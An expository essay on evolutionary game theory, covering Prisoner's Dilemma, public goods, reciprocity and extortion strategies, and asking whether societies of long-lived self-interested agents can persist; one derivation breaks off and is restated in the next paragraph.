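# Whether self-interested agents can persist in the long run: evolutionary arguments about future societies

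## The question and the terms it needs

Evolutionary arguments about future societies concern which kinds of agent remain after a very long period of competition. They apply a theory that biologists developed for animals and genes to populations of people, institutions or artificial minds. Suppose a society of rational, self-interested individuals who live for many centuries and have great personal power. They trade, keep their contracts as long as doing so benefits them, and have no ruler. After several thousand years, does anything like that society still exist, or have cooperators, tightly bound groups, single-minded expanders or one ruling power replaced it?

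Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind, have described several futures of roughly this kind. The ideal behind some of them is maximal individual choice through enhancement technology, which Hugh Desmond calls techno-libertarian success. Writers who ask where long competition leads have reached very different conclusions. The philosopher Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described futures in which unchecked competition gradually removes everything people care about, while Caleiro (2021), in *Altruism*, a dissertation in anthropology, concluded that altruism can remain stable up to cosmic scales of time. These claims may not conflict, because Bostrom worries about the loss of conscious beings who enjoy their lives, while Caleiro deals with behaviour that benefits others. A world could in principle have plenty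 of such behaviour and no such beings. Much of the difficulty comes from the words "self-interested" and "persist", each of which covers at least three different things.

### Three meanings of "self-interested"

In ordinary speech, "self-interested" describes a motive. Kraut (2025) applies the word to behaviour motivated solely by the desire to benefit oneself. In this sense, a self-interested agent acts for its own benefit and values the benefit of others only as a means to it. Such an agent can still help others, as when a surgeon saves many lives solely to earn money.

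Biologists define altruism and selfishness by their effects on fitness, not by motives. In the simplest case, fitness is the expected number of offspring. Biologically altruistic behaviour lowers the actor's own fitness and raises that of others, while biologically selfish behaviour does the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys. A monkey that gives an alarm call warns its neighbours of a predator but draws attention to itself. A monkey that keeps quiet benefits from other monkeys' calls and runs less risk, so it is biologically selfish whether or not it has any conception of its own interests.

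In the remaining sense, a self-interested agent wants there to be more of itself, or wants to control more of the world, as an end rather than a means.

It is easy to run the three together, because in a simple animal they tend to coincide. In people they come apart:

- A mother takes the last doses of a scarce medicine for her child, and other people's children go without. She gains fitness at others' expense, out of love for somebody else.
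- A couple decides to have no children and to spend the money on travel. They look after their own welfare very well, and their fitness is zero.
- An emulation, which is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain that runs as a person, works without rest or pleasure to pay for more copies of itself. It pursues its own spread and neglects its own welfare.

These cases are all psychologically plausible. The mother's case resembles an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if good care of children raises fitness, parents who really care may leave more descendants than parents who only pretend to. Bostrom uses sperm banks to make the same point as the couple's case. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible should probably donate as much as he can, but hardly any man does, because few people have much desire for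 reproductive success as such. As for the emulation, Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that at least some people alive today would, if they could run as software, make many copies of themselves and gladly give up their leisure to do it.

The distinction matters because selection acts on agents' motives only through what the agents do and leave behind. An argument that selection favours biological selfishness is therefore not enough to show that it favours self-interested agents. That conclusion also requires that agents who care only for their own benefit behave in the ways that spread. This premise looks doubtful for people who spend their wealth on their own enjoyment, since they might lose ground to generous cooperators or to expanders who enjoy nothing.

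### Three meanings of "persist"

To say that a society of self-interested agents persists can mean three things. It can mean that no other type can invade the society, so a few altruists or fanatical expanders who appear among its members eventually die out. It can mean that the society does not destroy itself through war, by exhausting something everybody needs, or through a weapon that one angry member can build. Or it can mean that the society does not lose to rival societies that are organised differently.

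Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. In a group of vervets where every monkey stays silent, a lone caller takes on extra risk for the benefit of the rest, so callers cannot spread and the silent type is secure. The same group may still die out while a neighbouring group full of callers flourishes. The group of callers does well against its rivals, but one silent mutant can begin to take it over from within. Self-destruction is a separate matter, since a society could be secure against invading types and stronger than all its neighbours and still destroy itself. Bostrom assumes at the start of his paper that no sudden cataclysm occurs. Later, when he considers a general war over resources, he supposes that nobody uses a doomsday weapon, and remarks that this "is not an innocuous supposition".

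Bostrom distinguishes two ways a type can lose to its rivals: it can run out of resources and become extinct, or it can survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a steadily shrinking fraction of the whole. Whether a shrinking fraction counts as failure depends on what one wants to know. A contented egoist may not care what share of the galaxy belongs to egoists, but he should care whether neighbours who have outgrown him will respect his property. Bostrom questions whether the slower-growing party could avoid being expropriated in the long run.

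### What selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and there is inheritance, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he also proposes formulations of his own.

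The conditions do not require a particular mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin says explicitly that cultural inheritance would do. In the society of long-lived individuals, a child may get its parents' genes, a neighbour may imitate a way of life that visibly succeeds, or somebody may copy an emulation along with its desires. Any of these can pass on a type, so "fitness" has to mean the expected number of offspring, copies or imitators that a type leaves. The conditions also apply to whole populations if those populations vary and give rise to others like themselves, in which case rivalry between societies can also be a form of selection.

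Selection does not require scarcity either. Lewontin's example is a pair of bacterial strains that divide at different speeds in more broth than they can use. To use invented figures, suppose the strains start in equal numbers, and one doubles every 20 minutes and the other every 25. In ten hours, the faster strain doubles 30 times and the slower one 24 times. Although nothing has harmed the slower strain and it is almost 17 million times as numerous as it was at the start, it has fallen from half of the population to one cell in 65.

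Replicator dynamics is the rule that turns such differences into a forecast: a type's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Counted in generations,

new share = old share × (fitness of the type ÷ average fitness of the population).

A type that makes up 10% of the population and has a fitness 1.2 times the average will make up 12% in the next generation. Selection can also occur in a society without births or deaths, if its members copy those who do better. Suppose each person occasionally picks someone else at random, compares their latest payoffs and, if the other person did better, switches to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) recounts Karl Schlag's 1998 result that this rule yields the replicator dynamics.

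### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of the conflict between individual and common advantage is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents meet once and cannot bind each other to an agreement. Each either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. With the usual illustrative numbers, an agent's payoffs are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
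| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the customary names for these payoffs: 5 is the temptation, 3 the reward, 1 the punishment and 0 the sucker's payoff. If the other agent cooperates, defecting brings 5 instead of 3. If the other agent defects, defecting brings 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better either way, so two agents who reason like this get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

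The numbers in the table can be read in two ways. If they measure how much each agent values the outcomes, the argument is about what a rational agent should choose. If they measure fitness, the argument is about which type will spread, and nobody has to choose anything. The two readings agree only where agents want the things that make their type multiply. The examples of the childless couple and the mother with the medicine illustrated the same gap between what agents want and what spreads their type.

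On the fitness reading, defection spreads through the whole population. Let *p* be the share of cooperators in a large population whose members meet at random. A cooperator earns 3*p* on average. A defector earns 5*p* from the cooperators it meets and 1 × (1 − *p*) from the defectors, which comes to 1 + 4*p*. The defector's lead is therefore 1 + *p*, which is positive whatever the mixture. If 1% of the population are defectors at the start and these payoffs are the whole of fitness, then by the rule above defectors form the majority after nine generations, and after twelve fewer than 3% of the population still cooperate. By then the average payoff has dropped from 2.99 to about 1.09, and almost everybody is worse off. Adding the same base fitness to every payoff would slow the process but not reverse it.

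An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. John Maynard Smith and George Price popularised the concept in 1973. Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea, remarking that Price "is better at having ideas than at publishing them" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*). A common strategy is stable if, for each possible mutant, it earns more against itself than the mutant earns against it. If those two payoffs are equal, the common strategy must earn more against the mutant than the mutant earns against its own kind. The tie rule matters because a mutant that does no worse than everyone else can become more common by chance until mutants begin to meet one another. If they do well together, they will then take over.

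Defection passes the test at the first step, since a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 while they earn 1. Cooperation fails, since a lone defector among cooperators earns 5 while they earn 3. So in a single encounter, a population of defectors persists in the sense that it resists invasion. This does not determine whether it would outlast a rival population whose members earn 3.

The result is less general than its simplicity suggests, because it depends on how agents meet and how they learn. In the models of Martin Nowak and Robert May, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, agents sit on a square grid and play only against their neighbours. With a temptation payoff of 2.8 and a reward of 1.1, defectors take over the whole grid. With a temptation payoff of 1.2, cooperators survive alongside defectors indefinitely, although defecting is still the better move in every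 encounter. Under the learning rule called replicator dynamics, a strategy that does worse than some other strategy in every circumstance dies out in the limit, provided all strategies are present at the start. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm proved in 2011 that some other rules, including ones that require more individual reasoning than imitation does, don't guarantee this. The bare model also leaves out memory and repeated meetings, which make cooperation based on reciprocity possible in Axelrod and Hamilton's *The evolution of cooperation* (1981).

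Replicator dynamics also leave out how new types arise, which matters for questions about the future. They can only change the proportions of types that already exist, so a population made up entirely of cooperators stays that way forever.

### What the future may change

Bostrom doubts that an advanced society could keep new types from appearing just by preventing copying errors. He thinks error-correcting codes and repeated checks could make accidental errors negligible, but minds also change through learning, new capacities, and untried combinations of mental parts. Agents that can edit their own preferences could also introduce variation deliberately. However, they could use the same ability to keep their values stable. For this, Bostrom suggests safety pacts, in which an agent authorises others to undo any change to itself that it would not have approved of beforehand.

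Copying would also speed up evolution. A human takes at least a decade and a half to grow up, but a copied emulation is an adult at once, and Bostrom says such a population could double in days or less. A process that needs thousands of years among humans might then take a few years or less. Very long lives would slow it down, because founders who neither age nor die can preserve their values without inheritance, provided, as Bostrom says, that those values do not drift. Long lives also give the same agents many more chances to meet again, so a single encounter becomes a poor model of how they deal with each other.

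The simple replicator model fits less well when agents differ greatly in power. It assumes a large population whose members are interchangeable apart from their strategies. An agent that can seize its neighbours' property, or have the law rewritten in its favour, is not interchangeable with the others, and its own goals may affect the outcome more than any population average.

The extreme case is a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level. It may or may not be a world government. A singleton has no outside rivals, so its only threats are invasion from within and self-destruction. It could also use taxes and prohibitions to decide which types of agent prosper. Bostrom argues that no lesser power could keep this up for long, because competitors that cared only about output would outgrow it.

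## Free riding in public goods

A society without a ruler still needs public goods, such as protection from epidemics or defence against a common enemy. Everyone in the group receives these benefits whether or not they contribute, so members are tempted to free ride, which means benefiting without contributing. The Prisoner's Dilemma describes this temptation for two agents, and the public goods game extends it to any number.

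### The game and its arithmetic

Each of *N* players decides whether to pay an amount *c* into a common pot. An organiser multiplies the pot by *r* and divides it equally among all *N* players, including those who paid nothing. A player who contributes adds *rc* to the pot and gets back only *rc* ÷ *N* of it, so whatever the others do,

net cost of contributing = *c*(1 − *r* ÷ *N*).

The group as a whole contributes *c* and receives *rc*, so it gains whenever *r* exceeds 1. If *r* exceeds *N*, each contributor gets back more than they put in, and there is no dilemma. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001) therefore require *r* to lie between 1 and *N* in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*.

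With five players, a multiplier of 3 and a contribution of 10, the payoffs are these:

| Number who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | – | 100 |
| 4 | 14 | 24 | 80 |
| 1 | −4 | 6 | 20 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The first free rider gains 4 by keeping his money and costs each of the other four players 6.

Now let groups of five form at random from a large population in which a share *x* contributes. Any player can expect 4*x* contributors among the other four members, whatever that player's own type. A free rider therefore earns 24*x* on average and a contributor 24*x* − 4. The gap of 4 is the net cost of contributing, and it is the same in every mixture. In its continuous form, the replicator equation gives

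rate of change of *x* = −*x*(1 − *x*) × *c*(1 − *r* ÷ *N*),

which is negative for every *x* between 0 and 1. To put invented figures on it, give everyone a base fitness of 100 per generation and start with 99% contributors. They lose their majority after about 136 generations and fall below 1% of the population some 117 generations later. The average payoff, which is 20*x*, drops from nearly 20 to almost nothing. The result depends on random grouping, since contributors who met one another more often than chance would have it could recover part of the cost.

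### Why stability is not survival

Universal free riding is evolutionarily stable in this game because a lone contributor earns −4 while nearly everybody else earns 0. But free riders, like the silent vervets, can die out even when contributors cannot invade. If members need an average payoff of 5 to replace themselves, the population starts to shrink once fewer than a quarter of them contribute. At that point free riders earn 6 and contributors earn 2, so selection still favours free riding even though its spread is causing the decline.

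Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when a population adapts in a way that drives it extinct. *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* models this in a vessel through which fresh nutrient flows at a steady rate. Cooperating microbes make an enzyme that turns the nutrient into food, and cheaters eat the food without making the enzyme. Cooperators can persist indefinitely by themselves. If even a tiny number of cheaters appears, the ratio of cooperators to cheaters falls from then on. The cheaters flourish until too few cooperators remain to make enough enzyme, and then both types die out.

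Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, describe the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells jointly build a structure that releases spores. Cheaters that don't help build the non-spore parts produce more spores of their own, and they can invade a population and drive it extinct. But free riding often does not lead to extinction. In *Melipona* bees, more larvae become queens than would be best for the colony, yet enough become workers to keep it going. Rankin and colleagues call the bacteria's case a "collapsing" tragedy and the bees' case a "component" tragedy.

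It is unknown how often free riding causes a population to collapse. According to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, many ecological models produce evolutionary suicide, but few empirical researchers have studied it. The evidence also tends to disappear along with the population. Rankin and colleagues expect living species to have robust defences against the common kinds of cheater, because species without such defences have died out. Animal cooperation is therefore a doubtful guide to the prospects of a new kind of society, which has not undergone that selection. Ronn, in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, likewise warns that survivorship bias can make cooperation look easier to achieve than it is.

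Diminishing returns are one of the things that can keep free riding from getting worse. Rankin and colleagues point out that an animal with a very large territory cannot use everything in it, so it gains little by taking more. Much the same is true of a person who wants a comfortable life. But an agent that wants to control as much of the world as possible keeps gaining by taking more, so diminishing returns may fail to restrain the self-interested agents who would do the most damage.

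### When the resource responds

In the basic game, the multiplier stays the same whatever the players do. Real pastures and fisheries change with use, which can change whether cooperating or defecting has the higher payoff. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) adds the state of the environment to the replicator equation as a second variable, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (replete). Agents meet in pairs. In a replete environment they face the Prisoner's Dilemma, so defecting has the higher payoff. In a depleted environment the payoffs for cooperating and defecting are swapped, so cooperating has the higher payoff. Cooperators restore the environment and defectors degrade it. If a cooperator restores it twice as fast as a defector degrades it, the environment improves whenever more than a third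 of the population cooperates.

Cooperators spread in the depleted environment and restore it. Defectors then invade and deplete it again, which allows cooperators to return. With these symmetrical payoffs, the population repeats the same cycle forever.

With other payoffs, the swings can grow or die away. Weitz and colleagues compare two ratios:

- In the replete environment, divide the gain from defecting against a defector by the gain from defecting against a cooperator.
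- In the depleted environment, divide the gain from cooperating with a defector by the gain from cooperating with a cooperator.

If the replete ratio is larger, the swings grow, and the population spends longer and longer near each extreme. If the depleted ratio is larger, the swings die away and the system settles at an intermediate state with some cooperators. In one of the paper's examples, the replete ratio is 0.5 and the depleted ratio is 0.17, and the swings grow. In another, the ratios are 0.33 and 0.63, and the swings die away. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much an agent gains by being the first to cooperate in a depleted environment. If defection is still the better choice there, everyone ends up defecting and the environment stays depleted. The same happens if cooperating there is better only when others do it too.

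Weitz and colleagues assume that the environment can recover from a nearly depleted state. This assumption matters a lot when the swings are growing, because each one brings the environment closer to full depletion. A fish stock that cannot recover below some minimum size would be lost during one of these swings. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, extend the approach to environments that grow or decay on their own or have tipping points. They find that the outcome also depends on how fast the environment changes compared with people's strategies, whereas in Weitz and colleagues' model this relative speed affects only the path to the outcome.

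Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments*, add feedback to the public goods game itself and drop the assumption that every contribution adds the same amount. Each contribution may add more than the one before, or less. If each adds more, the temptation to free ride can disappear once contributing is common. In the five-player example, if each contribution adds 14% more than the last, the fifth contributor gets back slightly over 10 from her own contribution of 10. The first gets back only 6, so contributing cannot spread when contributors are rare.

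Jiang and colleagues then let the players' behaviour change the game. Reinforcement becomes more likely as free riders multiply, and diminishing returns become more likely as contributors multiply. Depending on the parameters, the population ends in full defection, full cooperation, a stable mixture or a permanent cycle. However, the model assumes that a central third party regulates the environment to encourage cooperation when it is scarce. A society without a ruler has no such party unless its members pay for one, and that regulator is itself a public good.

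Other models add complications. *Three-state coevolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback* (2025) includes empty sites alongside cooperators and defectors, and *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) lets agents respond to earlier encounters. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) lists work in which the severity of punishment varies with the share of cooperators. However, Chen and Szolnoki (2018), in *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game*, found that well-adjusted punishment is not enough unless cooperators also take into account how fast the resource can regrow. Because these models allow so many outcomes, they cannot forecast a particular society's fate without measurements of how its resources recover and what people gain by restoring them.

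### The option to stay out

In the games so far, everyone has to play. In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, which Hauert and colleagues retell, a hunter may join the party or go off alone and catch a hare. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) adds this option to the public goods game. "Loners", who decline to take part, receive a fixed income whatever the others do. The model does not require players to have a memory, a reputation or any way of recognising free riders.

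When people can opt out of a public goods game, free riding earns the most if most people contribute, but staying out is better once free riders are common. If most people stay out, the groups that still form are small. With a multiplier of 3, a contributor in a group of two gets back 15 for every 10 she puts in, so contributing earns more than free riding and cooperation starts to spread again. Larger groups then form, and free riding again earns the most.

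The multiplier must exceed 1, and the loner's income must fall between what a member earns in a group of free riders and what a member earns in a group of contributors. With a multiplier of 3 and a contribution of 10, that means an income between 0 and 20. For regular cycles under the replicator dynamics, the multiplier must also exceed 2, because the smallest possible group has two members and each gets back only half of what a contribution produces. At 2 or below, brief bursts of cooperation interrupt long periods in which almost everybody is a loner.

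Over a full cycle, contributors, free riders and loners all average exactly the loner's income, so the cycles make nobody better off in the long run. If that income is 10 in the example with five players, everyone averages 10, although they could have had 20 by contributing all the time. A more productive public good does not raise this average. It also lowers the average share of contributors among those who take part, from half when the multiplier is 3 to a third when it is 4, because fewer contributors are then needed to make joining as good as staying out. A higher income for loners raises that share.

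Hauert and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics of the basic model is "highly degenerate", meaning that small changes to its assumptions can alter the form of the cycles. Cooperation itself appears less sensitive to such changes. In the 2002 paper's simulations, steady oscillations appear when players copy anyone who is doing better. If players instead switch to whatever strategy is currently best, the oscillations die away and leave a stable mixture of strategies. On a grid where players interact only with their neighbours and the loner's income equals one contribution, cooperators survive with any multiplier above 2, whereas they need a multiplier of about 3.9 when everyone has to take part.

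Experiments with people give some support to the idea that optional participation promotes cooperation. Hauert and colleagues note that in compulsory games, many players contribute a lot at first, but contributions fall to zero within a few rounds. The 2014 review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* reports that making participation optional led to smaller groups and promoted cooperation through oscillations. It also describes a later experiment with 90 students at Wenzhou University, in which contributors, free riders and loners coexisted.

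Changes in population size can act like voluntary exit. According to EvoLudo's *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*, cooperators in a public goods game who would vanish from an infinite population can coexist with free riders when population density varies. This limits the argument from evolutionary suicide, since a shrinking population may recover if its smaller groups make contributing worthwhile soon enough.

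### From the model to a future society

Rich and powerful agents can buy much of what they want, such as energy, computing power and living space, and keep others from using it, so these are not public goods. Free riding is a danger for public goods such as clear orbits around a planet, defence against engineered diseases, knowledge that nobody can keep secret, and the general expectation that people honour contracts. Restraint can also be a public good. Rankin and colleagues give the example of plants that grow tall to shade their neighbours, until all of them have spent their resources on height and none gets more light. An arms race among wealthy individuals would have the same form, with the added risk that someone uses the weapons.

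Technology may let one agent willingly supply some of these goods alone. Suppose that deflecting an asteroid is worth 50 to each of five agents. If it costs 200, none of them will pay for it alone. If the cost falls to 10, any of them would rather pay than go without, though each would prefer that somebody else did. Pure free riding is then no longer stable. If the five must choose simultaneously without consulting one another, the replicator dynamics lead to a population in which about a third of the agents act, and nobody acts in about 13% of groups. For very large groups this figure rises towards 20%, the cost divided by the benefit. Agents who can see what the others are doing should do much better, and so should a group with one member rich enough, or exposed enough to the danger, to pay regardless of what the rest do. The great personal power in some transhumanist futures would make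 free riding on such goods a smaller problem than it is today.

A single agent can destroy some public goods for everybody, and this danger grows as agents become more powerful. Ronn traces its growth from the stone axe, which could kill one person in a minute, to nuclear bombs that could kill billions. He argues that competition for resources and power drives the trend, and that states cannot simply opt out of it. The average level of cooperation hardly matters for such goods. If each of a million agents has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying the society, by malice or by mistake, the society has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000.

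Self-interest gives some protection, since an agent who expects to live for thousands of years has a strong reason not to destroy the world deliberately. It does less to prevent accidents. In a population of a million, each agent bears the whole burden of its own precautions while the other 999,999 receive nearly all the benefit, which makes safety a public good.

The mechanisms that restore cooperation in the models offer little protection against this danger. Feedback works only if the environment can recover, and voluntary participation requires a way to withdraw. Nobody can withdraw from a war that reaches everywhere, though settlers in distant star systems might regain that option. Rankin and colleagues suggest that selection among species can limit conflict, because species that destroy themselves leave room for others. Societies could benefit in the same way only if there were many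 of them, far enough apart that one could collapse without bringing down the rest.

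## How selfish agents can cooperate: repetition, reputation and punishment

A self-interested agent gains by defecting in a single encounter, but most dealings between people are repeated. A supplier who cheats a customer this year may lose her business next year. The strongest case for a lasting society of egoists rests on this repetition. Agents who expect to meet again can make their future cooperation depend on what the others do now, so they can cooperate without caring about each other.

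### The threshold for cooperation

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with the payoffs used earlier: temptation *T* = 5, reward *R* = 3, punishment *P* = 1 and sucker's payoff *S* = 0. After every round, they meet again with probability *w*. Both follow permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the other defects and defecting forever after that.

The expected number of rounds is 1 ÷ (1 − *w*), so an agent who keeps to the rule can expect *R* ÷ (1 − *w*) in total. An agent who defects gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which comes to *T* + *wP* ÷ (1 − *w*). Keeping to the rule is at least as good if

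In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent may do best by cooperating if its partner would respond to a single defection by defecting in every later round. Let *w* be the probability, after each round, that the two play again. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* the payoff to each when both cooperate, and *P* the payoff to each when both defect, with *T* > *R* > *P*. The agent's expected total from cooperating is at least as high as from defecting when *R* ÷ (1 − *w*) ≥ *T* + *wP* ÷ (1 − *w*), which simplifies to *w* ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*).

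With these payoffs, the threshold is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, so two egoists can cooperate if they expect at least two rounds on average. At *w* = 0.9, a cooperator expects a total payoff of 30 and a defector 14.

Milder retaliation deters defection only if the interaction is expected to last longer. An agent who plays tit for tat cooperates at first and then copies the partner's previous move. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (2016) recounts that this rule won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament of strategies submitted by theorists. An agent facing tit for tat can defect once and then cooperate again, accepting one round of retaliation. This brings 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, which is a better total unless *w* is at least two thirds.

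Very long lives are not enough to sustain cooperation, because it depends on how likely partners are to meet again. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a partner dies, moves away or loses interest. Partners who trade every year then have a 99% chance of meeting again (*w* = 0.99). If they trade once a century, *w* is about 0.37 and cooperation fails, although the agents live just as long. They would have to meet at least once every 68 years for cooperation to last.

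The agents also must not know which meeting will be their last. If they did, both would defect in it, so neither would have anything to lose by defecting in the meeting before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting, so they would defect from the start.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. García and van Veelen point out that strategies that never cooperate can also be stable in the repeated game. At *w* = 0.9, a player who uses permanent retaliation earns 30 with another retaliator and 9 with a defector, while a defector earns 14 with a retaliator and 10 with another defector. If the population pairs off at random, retaliators do better than defectors once they make up more than one seventeenth of it, but die out below that share. A society of egoists that starts with almost universal distrust could therefore stay that way, even though all its members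 would be better off if enough of them changed at once.

### Why the cooperative rule can erode

The threshold shows that no agent gains by breaking the rule while everyone else follows it. Evolutionary stability also requires that a rare type that does equally well must lose ground once its members start to meet one another. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, meets this requirement. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* (2002) describes fifteen years of further proofs for players in long-term relationships and notes that these results make it hard to predict which strategies can stay common.

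A long period of cooperation may erode the readiness to retaliate that sustains it. When nobody defects, agents who cooperate unconditionally earn as much as retaliators, so selection doesn't act against them and their number can grow by chance. At *w* = 0.9, a defector earns 50 from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from a retaliator, while any two agents who don't defect earn 30 each. Defectors can therefore invade once unconditional cooperators exceed four ninths of the population.

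A combination of rare types can also undermine tit for tat. A few agents might play a "suspicious" version, defecting in the first round and copying the other player afterwards. When one of them meets an ordinary tit-for-tat player, the two take turns defecting for as long as they interact, and at *w* = 0.9 the ordinary player earns about 24. A more patient player, who retaliates only after two defections in a row, ignores the first defection and earns 27, so patient players do better than tit-for-tat players as long as suspicious ones keep appearing.

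If agents sometimes defect by accident, even a cooperative population will have occasional retaliation, so it matters whether an agent knows how to retaliate. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, proved that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable under these conditions if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history of play. Boyd and Lorberbaum's result therefore does not mean that reciprocity must fail, but whether reciprocity is stable depends on details such as how often agents err and which alternative strategies appear. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

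### Why reciprocity weakens in large groups

An agent can punish a cheating partner by refusing to cooperate, but in a group this hurts everyone, including those who cooperated. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson concluded in 1988 that reciprocity could not explain cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with many players.

The threshold is too low to be the problem, even in a large group. If everyone in the earlier five-player public goods game contributes until somebody fails to, contributing brings 20 a round, while free riding brings 24 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore holds if players value a payoff next round at least one sixth as much as the same payoff now. In a group of 100 with the same multiplier of 3, the threshold is about 0.33.

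But such a rule is fragile. If each member accidentally fails to contribute in 1% of rounds, a group of five gets through a round without an accident 95% of the time, but a group of 100 does so only 37% of the time. Cooperation in the larger group would typically end within a round or two. The group could overlook a few failures, but then each member has a reason to fail deliberately. The rule is also much harder to establish in groups than in pairs. If a tenth of the population are reciprocators, a reciprocator meets another in one pairing out of ten, but finds itself in a group of five made up entirely of reciprocators only once in 10,000 times.

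Researchers disagree somewhat about how general the result is. Takezawa, in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, replaced the all-or-nothing rule with one under which people adjust their contributions to the others' average, and reported significantly different results. By contrast, Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, argued that reciprocity alone cannot sustain cooperation in large groups, because an agent's past behaviour has less influence on how others respond as a group grows. *Hunter-Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (2014) presents a model that predicts conditional cooperation will evolve only where groups are small and their members fairly closely related. A society of unrelated egoists could still run on contracts between pairs, but it would need something other than reciprocity to provide its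 public goods.

### Extortion

Repetition also gives a clever egoist a better option than simply cooperating or defecting. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) discovered a class of strategies that let one player force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. They named these zero-determinant strategies, after the step in the algebra that produces them. The player needs to remember only the previous round, and a longer memory gives the opponent no advantage.

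Some of these strategies are extortionate. The extortioner makes sure that her surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always a chosen multiple of the opponent's surplus. For a multiple of 3, she can cooperate with these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
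| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The opponent does best by always cooperating, which brings him about 1.91 a round and her about 3.73. In Press and Dyson's numerical trials, an opponent who made small changes to his behaviour whenever they raised his own score always ended up cooperating every round. An opponent who realises that she can change her strategy can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both their scores, in the hope that she will settle for less. Refusing gains him nothing if she has fixed her strategy and will not reconsider it.

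Extortion works much less well in a population, because extortioners also meet one another. They never cooperate after a mutual defection, so two of them end up with 1 each. In a population of only extortioners of this kind and unconditional cooperators, extortioners earn 3.73 while they are rare, and they spread. Once they make up four ninths of the population, both types average about 2.5, so extortion stops spreading and the cooperators persist.

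Opponents who fight back can eliminate zero-determinant players. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) tests a strategy that holds every opponent's score at 2 against "Pavlov", a player who repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. The zero-determinant player wins every match, by about 2.45 to 2. But Pavlov players earn 3 with each other, and in the replicator equations they drove the zero-determinant players to extinction from every starting mixture tried. Simulations with 1,024 agents, averaged over 40 runs, gave nearly the same result. When Adami and Hintze added mutation, populations that started with the zero-determinant strategy evolved away from it.

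Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that selection favours nearly the opposite type. A generous player makes sure that either both players get the full reward for cooperation or she falls further short of it than her opponent does. To hold out against other strategies, she must still make sure that an opponent who defects loses something too. When selection is weak, no other strategy has a selective advantage against her if the opponent's shortfall is at least (*N* + 1) ÷ (2*N* − 1) of hers in a population of *N*, which is just over half for 100 players.

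In 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players that all began with extortion, the average strategy moved to generosity. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy that uses one round of memory, populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict. In very small populations, however, extortioners were common and generous players almost absent. In a population of two, a player who outscores the opponent has outscored everyone else, and the low score that extortioners get from each other hardly matters. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) likewise reports that extortion is a passing stage in large populations. Extortion helps move these populations from selfishness to cooperation, though in the paper's model cooperation can break down and the cycle restart.

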